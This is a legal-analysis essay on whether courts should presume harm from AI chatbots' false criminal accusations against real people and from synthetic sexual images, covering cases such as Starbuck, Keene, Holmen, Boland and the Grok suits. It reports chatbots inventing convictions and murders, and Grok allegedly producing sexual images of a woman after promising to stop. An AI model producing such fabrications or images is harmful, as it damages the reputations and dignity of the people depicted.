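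Other Chinese courts have since ruled on false accusations made by AI. After Baidu's AI answer feature falsely stated that a lawyer had a criminal conviction, a court ordered the company to apologise, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). In June, MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reported that judges had ruled for a person whose reputation was damaged by an AI system's fabrication, but had not made providers liable for every mistake. The two reports may concern the same dispute.

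A court-ordered apology resembles a remedy that medieval church courts used. It avoids the need to put a value on a reputation. It may suit a lawyer whose clients will hear about it, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know who read the accusation.

### Warnings to users and complaints to the company

Google and OpenAI have defended themselves mainly by saying that they warn users their AI can make mistakes. Claimants who had told the company about a mistake have replied that it continued anyway.

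| Court | What the warning did | What the complaint did |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia (Walters) | Helped defeat the claim, since the only reader had seen it repeatedly | Walters never asked for a correction, which ruled out punitive damages |
| Delaware (Starbuck) | Undecided, because the judge had no evidence of what users saw | Letters to Google's lawyers helped support the allegation of actual malice |
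| Illinois (Keene) | Undecided, and Keene's lawyers say that their test searches showed no warning | Keene says that he complained three times and got apologies, and will use this to prove actual malice |
| Munich | Not enough to protect Google | Google had received two notices, and a similar summary appeared days later |

A warning can bear on three issues, which the courts have not always separated. It may change what readers take the words to mean, show that the company was careful, or reduce the harm because fewer people believe the answer. Cason used OpenAI's warnings for the first two. The Hangzhou court also counted warnings in the developer's favour when it assessed care.

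The first use is the hardest to justify outside unusual cases like Riehl's. A notice that an AI "may include mistakes" appears with true and false answers alike, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Goldman points out that these lawsuits would be pointless if such notices were enough to prevent liability. The Munich judges compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and in their view a label and some links were no better a defence. A developer could still use warnings to rebut a presumption of harm or reduce an award, but it would have to produce evidence that they make readers sceptical.

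Complaints may be the best evidence of actual malice against a company whose software wrote the words. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, after Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck sent two letters to the legal department in the summer of 2025, and all 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters. Adams held that the right people at Google might have read the letters, learned that the accusations were false and done nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, it would be evidence of actual malice.

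He still has much to prove. Delaware requires proof that particular people responsible for the statement had that state of mind, so knowledge held elsewhere in the company isn't enough. Adams did not know what the letters said. A chatbot also rarely repeats itself exactly, so Google can argue that a complaint about one invented crime did not warn it of the next. Keene has a stronger case on this point if his allegations hold up. On 15 June 2026, a year after his first complaints, an AI Overview allegedly still described him as serving a life sentence in the same North Carolina town. His amended complaint of 14 October lists further summaries from July and September, one of which called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

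If a public figure asks the company in a letter to correct a false accusation, and the company ignores the letter while the accusation continues to appear, the letter may help prove actual malice. That would support a claim to presumed damages in states that still allow them. Such a letter could also help a private person such as Ana prove negligence. In either case, it can help only with readers who saw the accusation after the company received it.

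### No award so far

In October 2025, PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that no American court had awarded damages in a defamation case about a chatbot. The 2026 rulings for Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River did not address damages. In Munich the publishers won an order and most of their legal costs.

Claimants have had no precedent to guide the amounts they claim. Starbuck is asking for $15 million. Keene's amended complaint gives a minimum of $2.5 million on its first page, but a later paragraph puts general damages at a minimum of "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas. If that means $250 million, it is a hundred times the first figure, and the complaint does not explain the difference.

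## Who saw the accusation, and who believed it

The harm a false accusation does to its victim depends partly on how many people read it. When a newspaper prints the accusation, both sides can usually find out how many people that was. In *Sullivan*, the court knew that about 35 copies of the advertisement had reached Montgomery County. A chatbot answers one user at a time, often in different words, and usually only the company has a record of who received what. The victim may have only a screenshot of her own conversation.

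### A number from the chatbot

Robby Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 users came from Google's AI, and Adams accepted only that it could be right. For that, she wrote in her opinion, the AI would have to track the users it gives information to, it would have to have counted them correctly, and Starbuck must not have manipulated it into producing the number. The tracking is the most doubtful condition, because a language model generates text from patterns in its training data and the input it is given, and it normally has no access to the company's usage records.

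Even a correct figure would not show how many people saw the 22 statements Starbuck is suing over, because it is supposed to count everyone who received something false about him. Adams inferred, as the rules required at that point in the case, that at least some of those users had seen the 22 statements. At trial, Starbuck will need actual readers. He has described two people who approached him but has not named them, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that finding them was "probably our problem at that stage".

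If Google kept its logs, they could show which accounts received which answers. They could not show what anyone thought on reading them.

### Presuming a reader and presuming harm

A claimant like Ana may be unable to prove that anyone else received the answer, or unable to prove that it hurt her. A presumption of harm solves only the second problem, because it applies only after she has proved publication.

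Courts also sometimes infer publication. Judge Rushing discussed examples in the Fourth Circuit's *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2024), a federal appeals case about a tenant's background report. In 1919 a Louisiana court let a claimant rely on the presumption that somebody reads a newspaper with a large circulation. A court may also infer that a business has looked at a credit report it requested and paid for. These inferences concern whether anyone read the material, and evidence can defeat them. A Kansas court could accept that thousands of people had read an article and still award nothing for lack of evidence that the claimant's reputation had suffered.

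The inference suits a chatbot better than a newspaper in one respect, because someone who types a question about Ana and waits for the reply almost certainly reads it, while a newspaper subscriber may never reach page 14. But the court must first know that someone other than Ana asked. If Ana found the accusation by typing in her own name, the court has no circulation from which to infer other readers. Google's AI Overviews fall somewhere in between. Evidence that people search for a name would suggest that some of them saw the summary above the results, though others may have scrolled past it.

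Under English law, a court must first decide whether the company is the publisher of its automated text. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) discusses a High Court case in which Google's search results had linked a training company with words like "scam". Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher, even after a complaint, because no human had reviewed the text and Google could not easily stop the words from reappearing. Binns and Edwards doubt that the case would bind a court considering a chatbot. The Court of Appeal later held that Google could become a publisher of material it hosted once it knew the material was there, and an Australian court rejected Eady's reasoning on the ground that search engines work exactly as their owners intend.

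Binns has a personal interest in the question. A website quoted him on whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor in future Harry Potter films, and it gave the wrong university for him. He had never spoken to the site, and he and Edwards assume that a chatbot invented the quotation. He can at least point to the website as a publication, but winning a case against it would not stop a chatbot from producing the quotation again.

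### 8,185 names and a terrorist list

The leading American decision on unread accusations, the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), also concerned a software error. The defendant, TransUnion, was one of the three big American credit reporting agencies. In 2002 it began offering businesses an extra check of their customers against a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the list, and American companies generally may not do business with anyone on it. TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people as potential matches.

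Sergio Ramirez was one of them. In February 2011 he and his wife, accompanied by his father-in-law, chose a car and agreed a price at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership then ran a credit check, and a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy without the alert, then disclosed the alert in a separate letter. He cancelled a holiday in Mexico.

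Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, himself included, to whom TransUnion had sent similar letters. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation instead of their actual damages. The jury heard about Ramirez's experience at the dealership but not about anyone else's. It awarded $7,337.30 per person, of which $984.22 was statutory damages and the rest punitive damages. That came to more than $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

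The Supreme Court reversed the judgment five to four on standing, the requirement in US federal courts that a claimant has suffered a concrete injury. Congress can create a right and set a sum of money for violating it, but someone the violation did not harm cannot collect that money in a federal court. Both sides had agreed that TransUnion sent businesses alerts about only 1,853 class members during the seven months in question. Justice Kavanaugh had "no trouble" finding that these people were injured, since their position was much like that of a defamation victim. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was literally true, but the Court thought that calling someone a potential terrorist did much the same harm as calling him a terrorist.

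The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but no business had received it. Kavanaugh compared these alerts to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. As the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes him in *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims*, "A letter that is not sent does not harm anyone". The risk that TransUnion might send the alert later did not entitle them to damages either, although a person who faces a serious and imminent risk may ask for an injunction. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the violation of a person's own legal right had traditionally been enough to sue.

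The majority therefore came close to presuming harm for the 1,853, since only Ramirez had shown that a business turned him away. It would not presume publication for the rest of the class. The class also complained about the format of TransUnion's letters, but only Ramirez had standing for that claim. According to SCOTUSblog, Kavanaugh noted that none of the others had shown they even opened the letters.

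Suppose a chatbot would call Ana an embezzler if anyone asked, but nobody has. The accusation is like the letter in the drawer, except that any member of the public can see it by typing her name. On Kavanaugh's reasoning she could not recover damages in a federal court, but she might get an order against the company if she could show that someone was likely to ask soon. State courts can be more generous. *Doe v. Chao* depended on the wording of one Act, while *TransUnion* limits every federal statute that sets a fixed sum, but neither decides what a state court may do under state law. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of the ruling, warns that state judges may adopt the federal view anyway.

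### The manager who had not heard of OFAC

Marco Fernandez had a stronger claim than the 6,332, because a business had received the alert about him, but the Fourth Circuit still ruled against him. In 2018 he returned from a deployment with the U.S. Navy and applied for a flat in Maryland. The landlord bought a screening report from RentGrow. RentGrow's software flagged anyone whose first and last names were each within a character or two of a name on the OFAC list, and it matched him with Mario Alberto Fernandez Santana, from Zapopan, Mexico, who was seven years older and had links to a drug trafficking organisation.

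The same report attributed criminal records in California to him, and the landlord turned him down. Two days later, after he explained that the records belonged to someone else, the landlord accepted him. He sued over those records separately, and his class action concerned only the OFAC alert.

The senior property manager, Porsche Kemp, testified that she was not sure what OFAC was and didn't know whether she had ever looked at that section of a report. The trial judge thought this did not matter, since RentGrow had sent the alert to a third party, and suggested that Kemp might have seen it and forgotten. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that an accusation damages a reputation only if someone reads it and understands what it means, and the evidence indicated that nobody had. Judge Niemeyer agreed but called the case close.

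It would have been enough for Fernandez to show that one person had read and understood the alert, even if she did not act on it and it did not cost him the flat. The court also left open that the alert could have caused a concrete injury without anyone reading it, if it had lowered a score that the landlord relied on. That will matter when an AI answer goes to another program, such as recruitment software that gathers information on applicants. In *TransUnion* the Supreme Court wanted evidence that people had read the files, "not merely processed" them.

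Ana would need slightly different proof in different courts. Delaware courts, for example, do not consider whether the recipient believed the words. But in a federal court, her case could fail if a user testified that he had closed the window before reaching the word "embezzlement".

### A story with one known reader

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer stated that two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had been found dead in a pond near their home in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. None of this happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between them resembled the one in the answer. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

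The murder accusation is very grave, but Holmen is its only known reader. Noyb says the answer could damage his private life if it leaked or reappeared in his home town. According to a statement reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, he was most frightened that somebody could read the answer and believe it. Defamation law gives him no remedy for that fear because he has no evidence of publication.

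It would be difficult to show that ChatGPT made the accusation to anyone else. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes tests of five chatbots, none of which reproduced the answer. noyb told The Decoder that the answer had appeared in other accounts but did not share the evidence. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same conversation, and noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation, so outsiders cannot rule out that his earlier questions influenced it.

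Holmen's complaint relies instead on European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and does not require him to show that anyone read the accusation. noyb wants the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the answer and adjust its model. It has not asked for compensation. According to Dawn (2025), noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but maintained that the false information remained in the system.

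Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over as lead regulator in mid-2025, according to noyb. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, found no decision or fine. The complaint was still with the Irish regulator in October 2026, according to *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, by Jansen, a privacy specialist at Volkswagen, and a co-author. They think whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The murder story would probably count as personal data under that test, since it named a real person and included true details of his life.

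### How often models invent facts about people

In 2023, models readily made false accusations. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely said a court had found Lemley, a Stanford law professor, liable for misappropriating trade secrets, probably because he has written academic articles about trade secrets. ChatGPT 4.0 did not make this claim.

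Newer tests mostly measure milder mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models all got the title and year wrong when asked for the title of one researcher's dissertation. *FactNet* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, was wrong without web search on 31.7% of a sample of English-language facts about people and organisations, and declined to answer only 2.5% of the time.

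Language models seem to make more errors about obscure people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions that each required a choice between two scientists. All eight configurations had lower error rates when at least one of the two was in the top 1% for fame. The rate was 5% instead of 11% for one GPT configuration, and 28% instead of 38% for one DeepSeek configuration. Little-known people such as a school bookkeeper may therefore be at greater risk, although choosing the wrong scientist from a pair is a very different error from inventing a conviction.

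*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the closest test to Ana's case. The developers of this open model asked it about real private people and tried to get it to go along with an invented lawsuit. The model refused in the vast majority of cases. When it did answer, it added a disclaimer or gave a description that could not reasonably be connected to a real person. It almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in the one language tested that has little training text. The developers report no percentages, and they released the model.

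Web search helps, as Holmen's case suggests, but it doesn't prevent every false accusation. AI Overviews are attached to a search engine, and they still wrongly said that James Keene had been sentenced to life in prison and that Wolf River faced a lawsuit. Even a very low error rate produces many false accusations when enough people ask. The error rate determines how many people are in Ana's position, but whether the law should presume that they were harmed depends on what people did after reading the accusations.

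### Whether readers check, and whether corrections work

Henderson and colleagues gave several reasons to expect readers to believe an invented accusation. Chatbots are right about many things, many people don't know that they make things up, and a false story comes with the same kinds of details as a true one, such as newspaper quotations, though the articles quoted do not exist. They did not measure whether readers believed such accusations.

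Behavioural evidence from search points the same way. The Pew Research Center, in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They followed a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Someone who leaves without clicking has not necessarily believed the summary, and an employer who reads that an applicant is a criminal has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe. Still, the figures weaken Google's argument that Keene's readers could have followed the link to Wikipedia.

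Warnings about a particular answer can work. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in words like those in the title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The experiment did not test the permanent notice that chatbots show with every answer.

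A correction may not undo the damage. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) showed people a damaging false claim about a politician and immediately corrected it. Even readers who accepted the correction thought worse of the politician than people who had never seen the claim. Dun & Bradstreet could send a correction to all five subscribers who had received its false report on Greenmoss. A chatbot company could do the same for logged-in users, but a victim who complains normally gets, at most, a change to future answers, which doesn't notify people who already saw the accusation.

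### What employers do with an accusation

Hiring experiments give the best evidence of what happens when someone believes an accusation. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2003) sent pairs of young men to apply for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The men in each pair took turns reporting a drug conviction and 18 months in prison. Employers called back 34% of white applicants without a record and 17% of those with one, compared with 14% and 5% of black applicants.

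An arrest does less damage than a conviction. In *The Edge of Stigma* (2014), Uggen and colleagues repeated the exercise for 300 entry-level jobs, with one man in each pair reporting an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. His callback rate was about 4 percentage points lower. In interviews, employers distinguished between arrests and convictions. It therefore matters which one a chatbot's answer mentions. In Ana's case, the answer supposedly included a court conviction, the more damaging of the two.

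Schwartz and Skolnick (1962), in *Two Studies of Legal Stigma*, tested how much an official correction helps a job applicant. They showed each of 100 employers one of four versions of a labourer's file, with 25 employers per version, and counted how many were interested in hiring him.

| What the file said about the man | Employers interested, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No mention of any criminal case | 9 |
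| Tried for assault and acquitted, with a letter from the judge confirming it | 6 |
| Tried for assault and acquitted, no letter | 3 |
| Convicted of assault | 1 |

With groups this small, the difference between nine and six could be due to chance. But an acquittal alone clearly did not leave the man as well off as someone who had never been accused.

All of these employers got their information from the applicant or his file, so they had no reason to doubt it. A chatbot is a weaker source, and a school that ran a criminal record check on Ana would find nothing. But someone narrowing 60 applications to six might type the names into a chatbot and reject her before running any checks.

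### From readers to the share who are harmed

If each reader has the same chance p of believing an accusation, and each makes up their own mind, the chance that at least one of n readers believes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured p for accusations by chatbots, so the values in this table are assumptions.

| Chance that any one reader believes it | 1 reader | 12 readers | 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
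| 20% | 20% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 22% | 87% |

The last row also fits a stricter definition of harm, under which Ana must suffer a tangible loss. If a fifth of readers believe the accusation, and one in ten of those is able to refuse her a job or a contract and does, each reader has a 2% chance of causing her such a loss. Twelve readers would then cause one in about a fifth of cases, well below the 53% at which, on the earlier illustrative assumptions, a presumption starts to make fewer mistakes than a rule requiring proof. If harm means only that somebody now thinks she is a thief, twelve readers are probably enough to justify a presumption, provided that about one reader in 16 believes the chatbot.

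The formula's figures are too high when readers resemble each other. Twelve testers who all know that the chatbot makes things up are closer to one independent reader than to twelve. The figures can also be too low, because a reader may repeat the story. If one of Holmen's neighbours had a screenshot, the others could see the accusation without using the chatbot.

If the only reader is anonymous, the presumption is hard to justify unless more than half of such readers believe what they read. It is easier to justify when the reader has a decision to make, such as a concert organiser or hiring manager asking about someone by name, because a false answer is much more likely to do harm and the victim is in the worst position to find out.

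## Synthetic sexual depictions

Unlike a false accusation, a fake nude can injure the person it shows even when nobody believes it is real. Suppose Clara, a pharmacist, has a colleague who runs one of her holiday photographs through a "nudify" app, which replaces the clothes in a picture with an invented naked body. He sends the result to eight workmates with the caption "AI, obviously". None of them thinks Clara posed for it, but she has to keep working with eight people who have seen a realistic picture of her naked.

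### What a label leaves untouched

Clara would probably lose a defamation case, because workmates who read the caption would not take the picture as fact. Without the caption she would have a case, but making it would be unpleasant. The false statement would be that she had posed naked, and she would have to argue, perhaps against her own view, that right-thinking people look down on anyone who does.

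People seem to judge sexual fakes differently from other fakes. In experiments published in 2021 by Carly Pace and the law professor Matthew Kugler, American adults judged fake videos of real people. They thought fake pornography was very wrong, and labelling it as fictional did not make it seem any less wrong, whereas a label made non-sexual fakes seem substantially less wrong. The participants were onlookers, not victims, but their answers suggest that people object to most fakes because they deceive, and to sexual ones for some other reason.

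That other reason is loss of control over one's sexual image. Someone has this control if she can decide who sees her naked or in a sexual act, and a realistic imitation takes that decision away much as a stolen photograph does. Clara didn't agree to the picture, so she has lost this control even if her reputation is unharmed and her workmates think worse only of the man who sent it. Goodyear (2026) treats deepfakes as the latest likeness-making technology to threaten human dignity, and Mohlin (2025) argues that laws should define the wrong by the resulting image and what it does to the victim.

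The two interests can overlap. If the picture reaches a recruiter without its caption, Clara may also lose a job, and that part of her injury is ordinary damage to reputation.

### How many people, and how badly

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for a 2024 paper. About 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or otherwise dealing in it. Younger people report being victims more often. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Both surveys miss victims who don't know that a deepfake of them exists. The first survey included only a few hundred victims and the second about 70, so any breakdown of what happened to them is based on small samples.

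The best-known figures on the effects come from people whose real images had leaked. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group, ran an online survey in the early 2010s that 361 victims answered:

- 93% reported significant emotional distress.
- 82% reported significant impairment in their social life, their work or some other important area.
- 26% had taken time off work or cut back their studies.
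- 8% had left a job or dropped out of school.

People who find a campaign's website and fill in its survey are likely to be among the worst affected, so 93% is almost certainly too high for victims in general. It may be less misleading for people who sue, since they are also likely to be among the worst affected. The last two figures show that most respondents kept their jobs, so a law that required proof of financial loss would leave most of them without a claim.

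It is less clear how well the figures apply to synthetic images. A leaked photograph shows the victim's actual body, and often a former partner has betrayed her by sharing it, whereas she can truthfully say that the body in a fake isn't hers. But she could have prevented the fake only by never appearing in a photograph, and she can't know how many more exist. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill about sexual deepfakes, finds that victims may be afraid to go out in case strangers have seen the images, and may withdraw from the internet and public debate. These findings are legislators' statements and include no numbers.

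Distress is also easier to prove than damage to reputation, as Justice Powell pointed out in *Carey*. Clara can describe how she felt on Monday, and her workmates can describe how she behaved. But the rough test for presuming harm still favours her. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 90% of such images harm their victims, that 80% of harmed victims could prove it, and that defendants could expose 20% of the unharmed claimants. Out of every 100 claimants, requiring proof would then wrongly turn away 18, while a presumption would wrongly compensate 8. If 95% of harmed victims could prove it, a presumption would lead to slightly more mistakes than requiring proof. This arithmetic leaves out the burden that proving harm places on the victim, which an American appeals court gave as one reason for dispensing with proof in the leading case.

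### Two girls who did not know

In February 2004 Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and technology expert, downloaded photographs of two girls, aged five and six, from a stock photography website. He altered one photograph and put the other girl's face on a picture of an adult, so that both girls appeared in sexual scenes. He wanted to help men charged with possessing child pornography by arguing that a viewer could not tell whether a picture showed a real child. He used the images as an expert witness in two Ohio proceedings and a federal trial in Oklahoma.

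FBI agents searched Boland's home. In 2007 he admitted breaking federal law, in an agreement that spared him a trial, and published an apology in a lawyers' journal. The girls' families then sued him under 18 U.S.C. 2255, which lets people sue over certain federal sex crimes they suffered as children. The trial judge first ruled for Boland, reasoning that the law exempted expert witnesses. An appeals court found no such exemption, and back in the trial court each girl won $150,000. Judge Sutton (2012) wrote the opinion in *Jane Doe, et al v. Dean Boland*, in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the awards.

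The girls had no evidence of any loss. N.D. Ohio's *Doe et al v. Boland* (2011) recorded that both sides agreed neither girl knew about the images. Boland argued that an altered image harms a child only if she learns about it while still a child and suffers psychologically as a result. Sutton answered that the same argument would excuse someone who collects real child pornography and never shows it to anybody. He thought the images could haunt the girls in later years whether or not they ever saw them, and that creating and first showing them had already done harm.

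Victims did not have to prove their damages, because section 2255 provided that a victim "shall be deemed to have sustained damages of no less than $150,000". Boland argued that this minimum applied only to claimants who had first proved some damages, as the Supreme Court had held for the Privacy Act in *Doe v. Chao*. But section 2255, unlike the Privacy Act, treated every victim as having suffered the damage. Sutton added that Boland's reading would defeat the statute's purpose, because a damages hearing could hurt the child again and there was little point in making her prove a figure that the court would then replace with the statutory one.

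That reason would hold even if every victim could easily prove her distress, because the presumption spares her from having to do so. Ana, by contrast, needs a presumption because her evidence is what other people privately think. The reason to spare the victim is stronger for a child than for an adult, though Clara might reasonably drop her case if she had to describe her distress in front of the man who caused it.

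Sutton compared the girls' injury to defamation, since the images attacked their reputations, but that poorly describes what happened in court. Boland showed "before-and-after" versions of the images to demonstrate how he had changed them, so people in the courtroom knew the scenes were fake. If the girls were harmed there, it was because strangers saw sexual images made from their photographs. The award makes more sense as compensation for lost control over their images than for lost reputation.

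As Sutton conceded, it is also a large sum for a man who meant to help defendants and not to hurt the children. The award under Section 2255 does not depend on motive or audience size, and Boland's audience consisted of lawyers, court staff and others in the room. Congress reworded the section in 2018, so a victim now chooses between her actual damages and a fixed $150,000.

### Adults in the United States

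Adults have a weaker claim. Since 2022, 15 U.S.C. 6851, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, has let a person sue anyone who disclosed an intimate image of her knowing that she had not consented, or recklessly ignoring that possibility. She can claim her legal costs and either her actual damages or $150,000, and she does not have to prove any loss to get the fixed sum. In a case in the federal court for the Middle District of Alabama, over a private video that had reached Facebook, the claimant gave up any claim to actual damages and asked for the $150,000.

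That video was real, and whether section 6851 covers fakes is unsettled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), because the section does not mention them. Its definition covers pictures that show the uncovered genitals "of an identifiable individual". Clara's colleague can argue that the genitals in his picture belong to nobody. Clara can answer that the law defines a depicted individual as someone whose body appears "in whole or in part", that her face is part of her body, and that the picture plainly depicts her.

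The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, also offers support for both readings of "intimate visual depiction" in section 6851. The Act creates separate crimes for intimate images and digital forgeries, which suggests that Congress thought the phrase did not include fakes. But it also defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction and takes the definition of that term from section 6851, which suggests that the phrase did include them.

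The DEFIANCE Act would settle the argument by adding fakes to section 6851. It covers any realistic intimate image of an identifiable person made or altered with software. The victim could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed such an image, who made or kept it intending to disclose it, or who asked for it and received it. She could claim $150,000 without proving a loss, or $250,000 if the conduct was related to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual damages plus the defendant's profits. For the profits, she would have to prove only the defendant's total revenue, and the defendant would have to prove which expenses to deduct. Courts could let her use a pseudonym and could keep the images in their own custody. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later.

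The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. It has been at the House's desk without a vote since then, according to *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) by Semblen, a site that tracks the positions of members of Congress. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to Washington to press for a House vote, CBS News reported on 17 November in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before it adjourns in December.

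### British Columbia and Australia

British Columbia law already does most of what the DEFIANCE Act proposes, but with much smaller damages. The province's Intimate Images Protection Act, in force since January 2024, covers images that show a person nude, nearly nude or in a sexual act, "whether or not the image has been altered in any way". Without proving damage, victims can sue anyone who shares such an image or threatens to. They can take the case to the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which works mostly online and does not require a lawyer. In 2025 the province raised the tribunal's limit on damages from the original $5,000 to $75,000.

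The tribunal can also order people and websites to delete an image. In 2025 it imposed a $100,000 penalty on X, the social network, for not fully obeying such an order. X had blocked the image for users in Canada but left it visible elsewhere. Like the fines that back the Munich order against Google, the penalty was not compensation. A quick order to delete the picture might help Clara more than money would.

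Australia took a broader approach. Since 10 June 2025, people there have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy without proof of damage. The law covers misuse of information about a person whether or not the information is true, so a defendant cannot defeat a claim just by saying that a depiction is fake. The claimant must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, that the invasion was serious, and that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. The court sets the award, up to a ceiling of A$478,550 for distress and punishment combined, or the corresponding defamation limit if that is higher.

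These conditions fit Clara's case because her colleague acted on purpose. The seriousness requirement keeps out trivial claims, which a presumption of harm would otherwise let in. But victims cannot bring the claim against anyone under 18, including a schoolboy who makes fake nudes of his classmates, even though the Thorn figures suggest that teenagers are frequent victims.

| Law | Covers fakes? | What the victim can claim without proving loss |
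|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2255 (US, child victims) | Yes, on the Sixth Circuit's reading | $150,000 |
| 15 U.S.C. 6851 (US) | Unsettled | $150,000 |
| DEFIANCE Act (US, not yet law) | Yes | $150,000, or $250,000 in aggravated cases |
| Intimate Images Protection Act (British Columbia) | Yes | An amount that the tribunal sets, now up to $75,000 |
| Privacy tort (Australia) | Probably, since the information need not be true | An amount that the court sets, up to a ceiling |

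### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The most prominent American law on the subject is not in the table because it gives victims no claim for damages. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–12* (2025), the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone, including a digital forgery, online without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act also requires websites and apps that carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection agency, enforces it.

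The Act does not presume harm to an adult victim either. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the publisher meant to cause harm or that the image did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm. For a child, they must instead prove that the publisher wanted to humiliate the child or arouse somebody. It makes sense for a criminal court to demand more proof than a civil one, since the defendant may go to prison.

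The Act might not apply to Clara's colleague. It does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could take the word to mean making something generally known. Sending a picture to eight people might not qualify, although one reader would be enough for publication in defamation law.

A victim can receive money indirectly, because a court that convicts someone must order restitution for the victim's losses. The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio. According to The Public's Radio's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, he had used dozens of AI platforms to create more than 700 images for a website devoted to child sexual abuse. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of children, and publishing digital forgeries. Prosecutors will not take up most victims' cases, and restitution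 still requires proof of loss.

### The suits over Grok

The largest group of lawsuits over synthetic sexual images concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok could post pictures directly on X when users asked, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request for an altered version.

Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her as an adult, put her childhood likeness in a string bikini, and kept generating images after promising to stop. She also claims strict product liability, which would make Grok's maker liable without proof of carelessness. In a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company*, she described "serious pain and mental distress" and fear of the people who had seen the images. xAI had the case moved to federal court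 and countersued her the same day.

In a proposed class action in California, xAI wanted the women suing to reveal their names. On 30 July a judge refused because the women's fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. This is the closest any reported ruling has come to the question of harm. The judge accepted that suing over the images could injure the women, but did not find that the images had injured anybody. Sutton had a similar worry about putting victims through a hearing on damages.

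The other rulings have been about where the cases should be heard. In July, a New York judge refused to delay the transfer to Texas of a woman's suit over nude pictures that users had posted, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In September, a California judge declined to pause the class action or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

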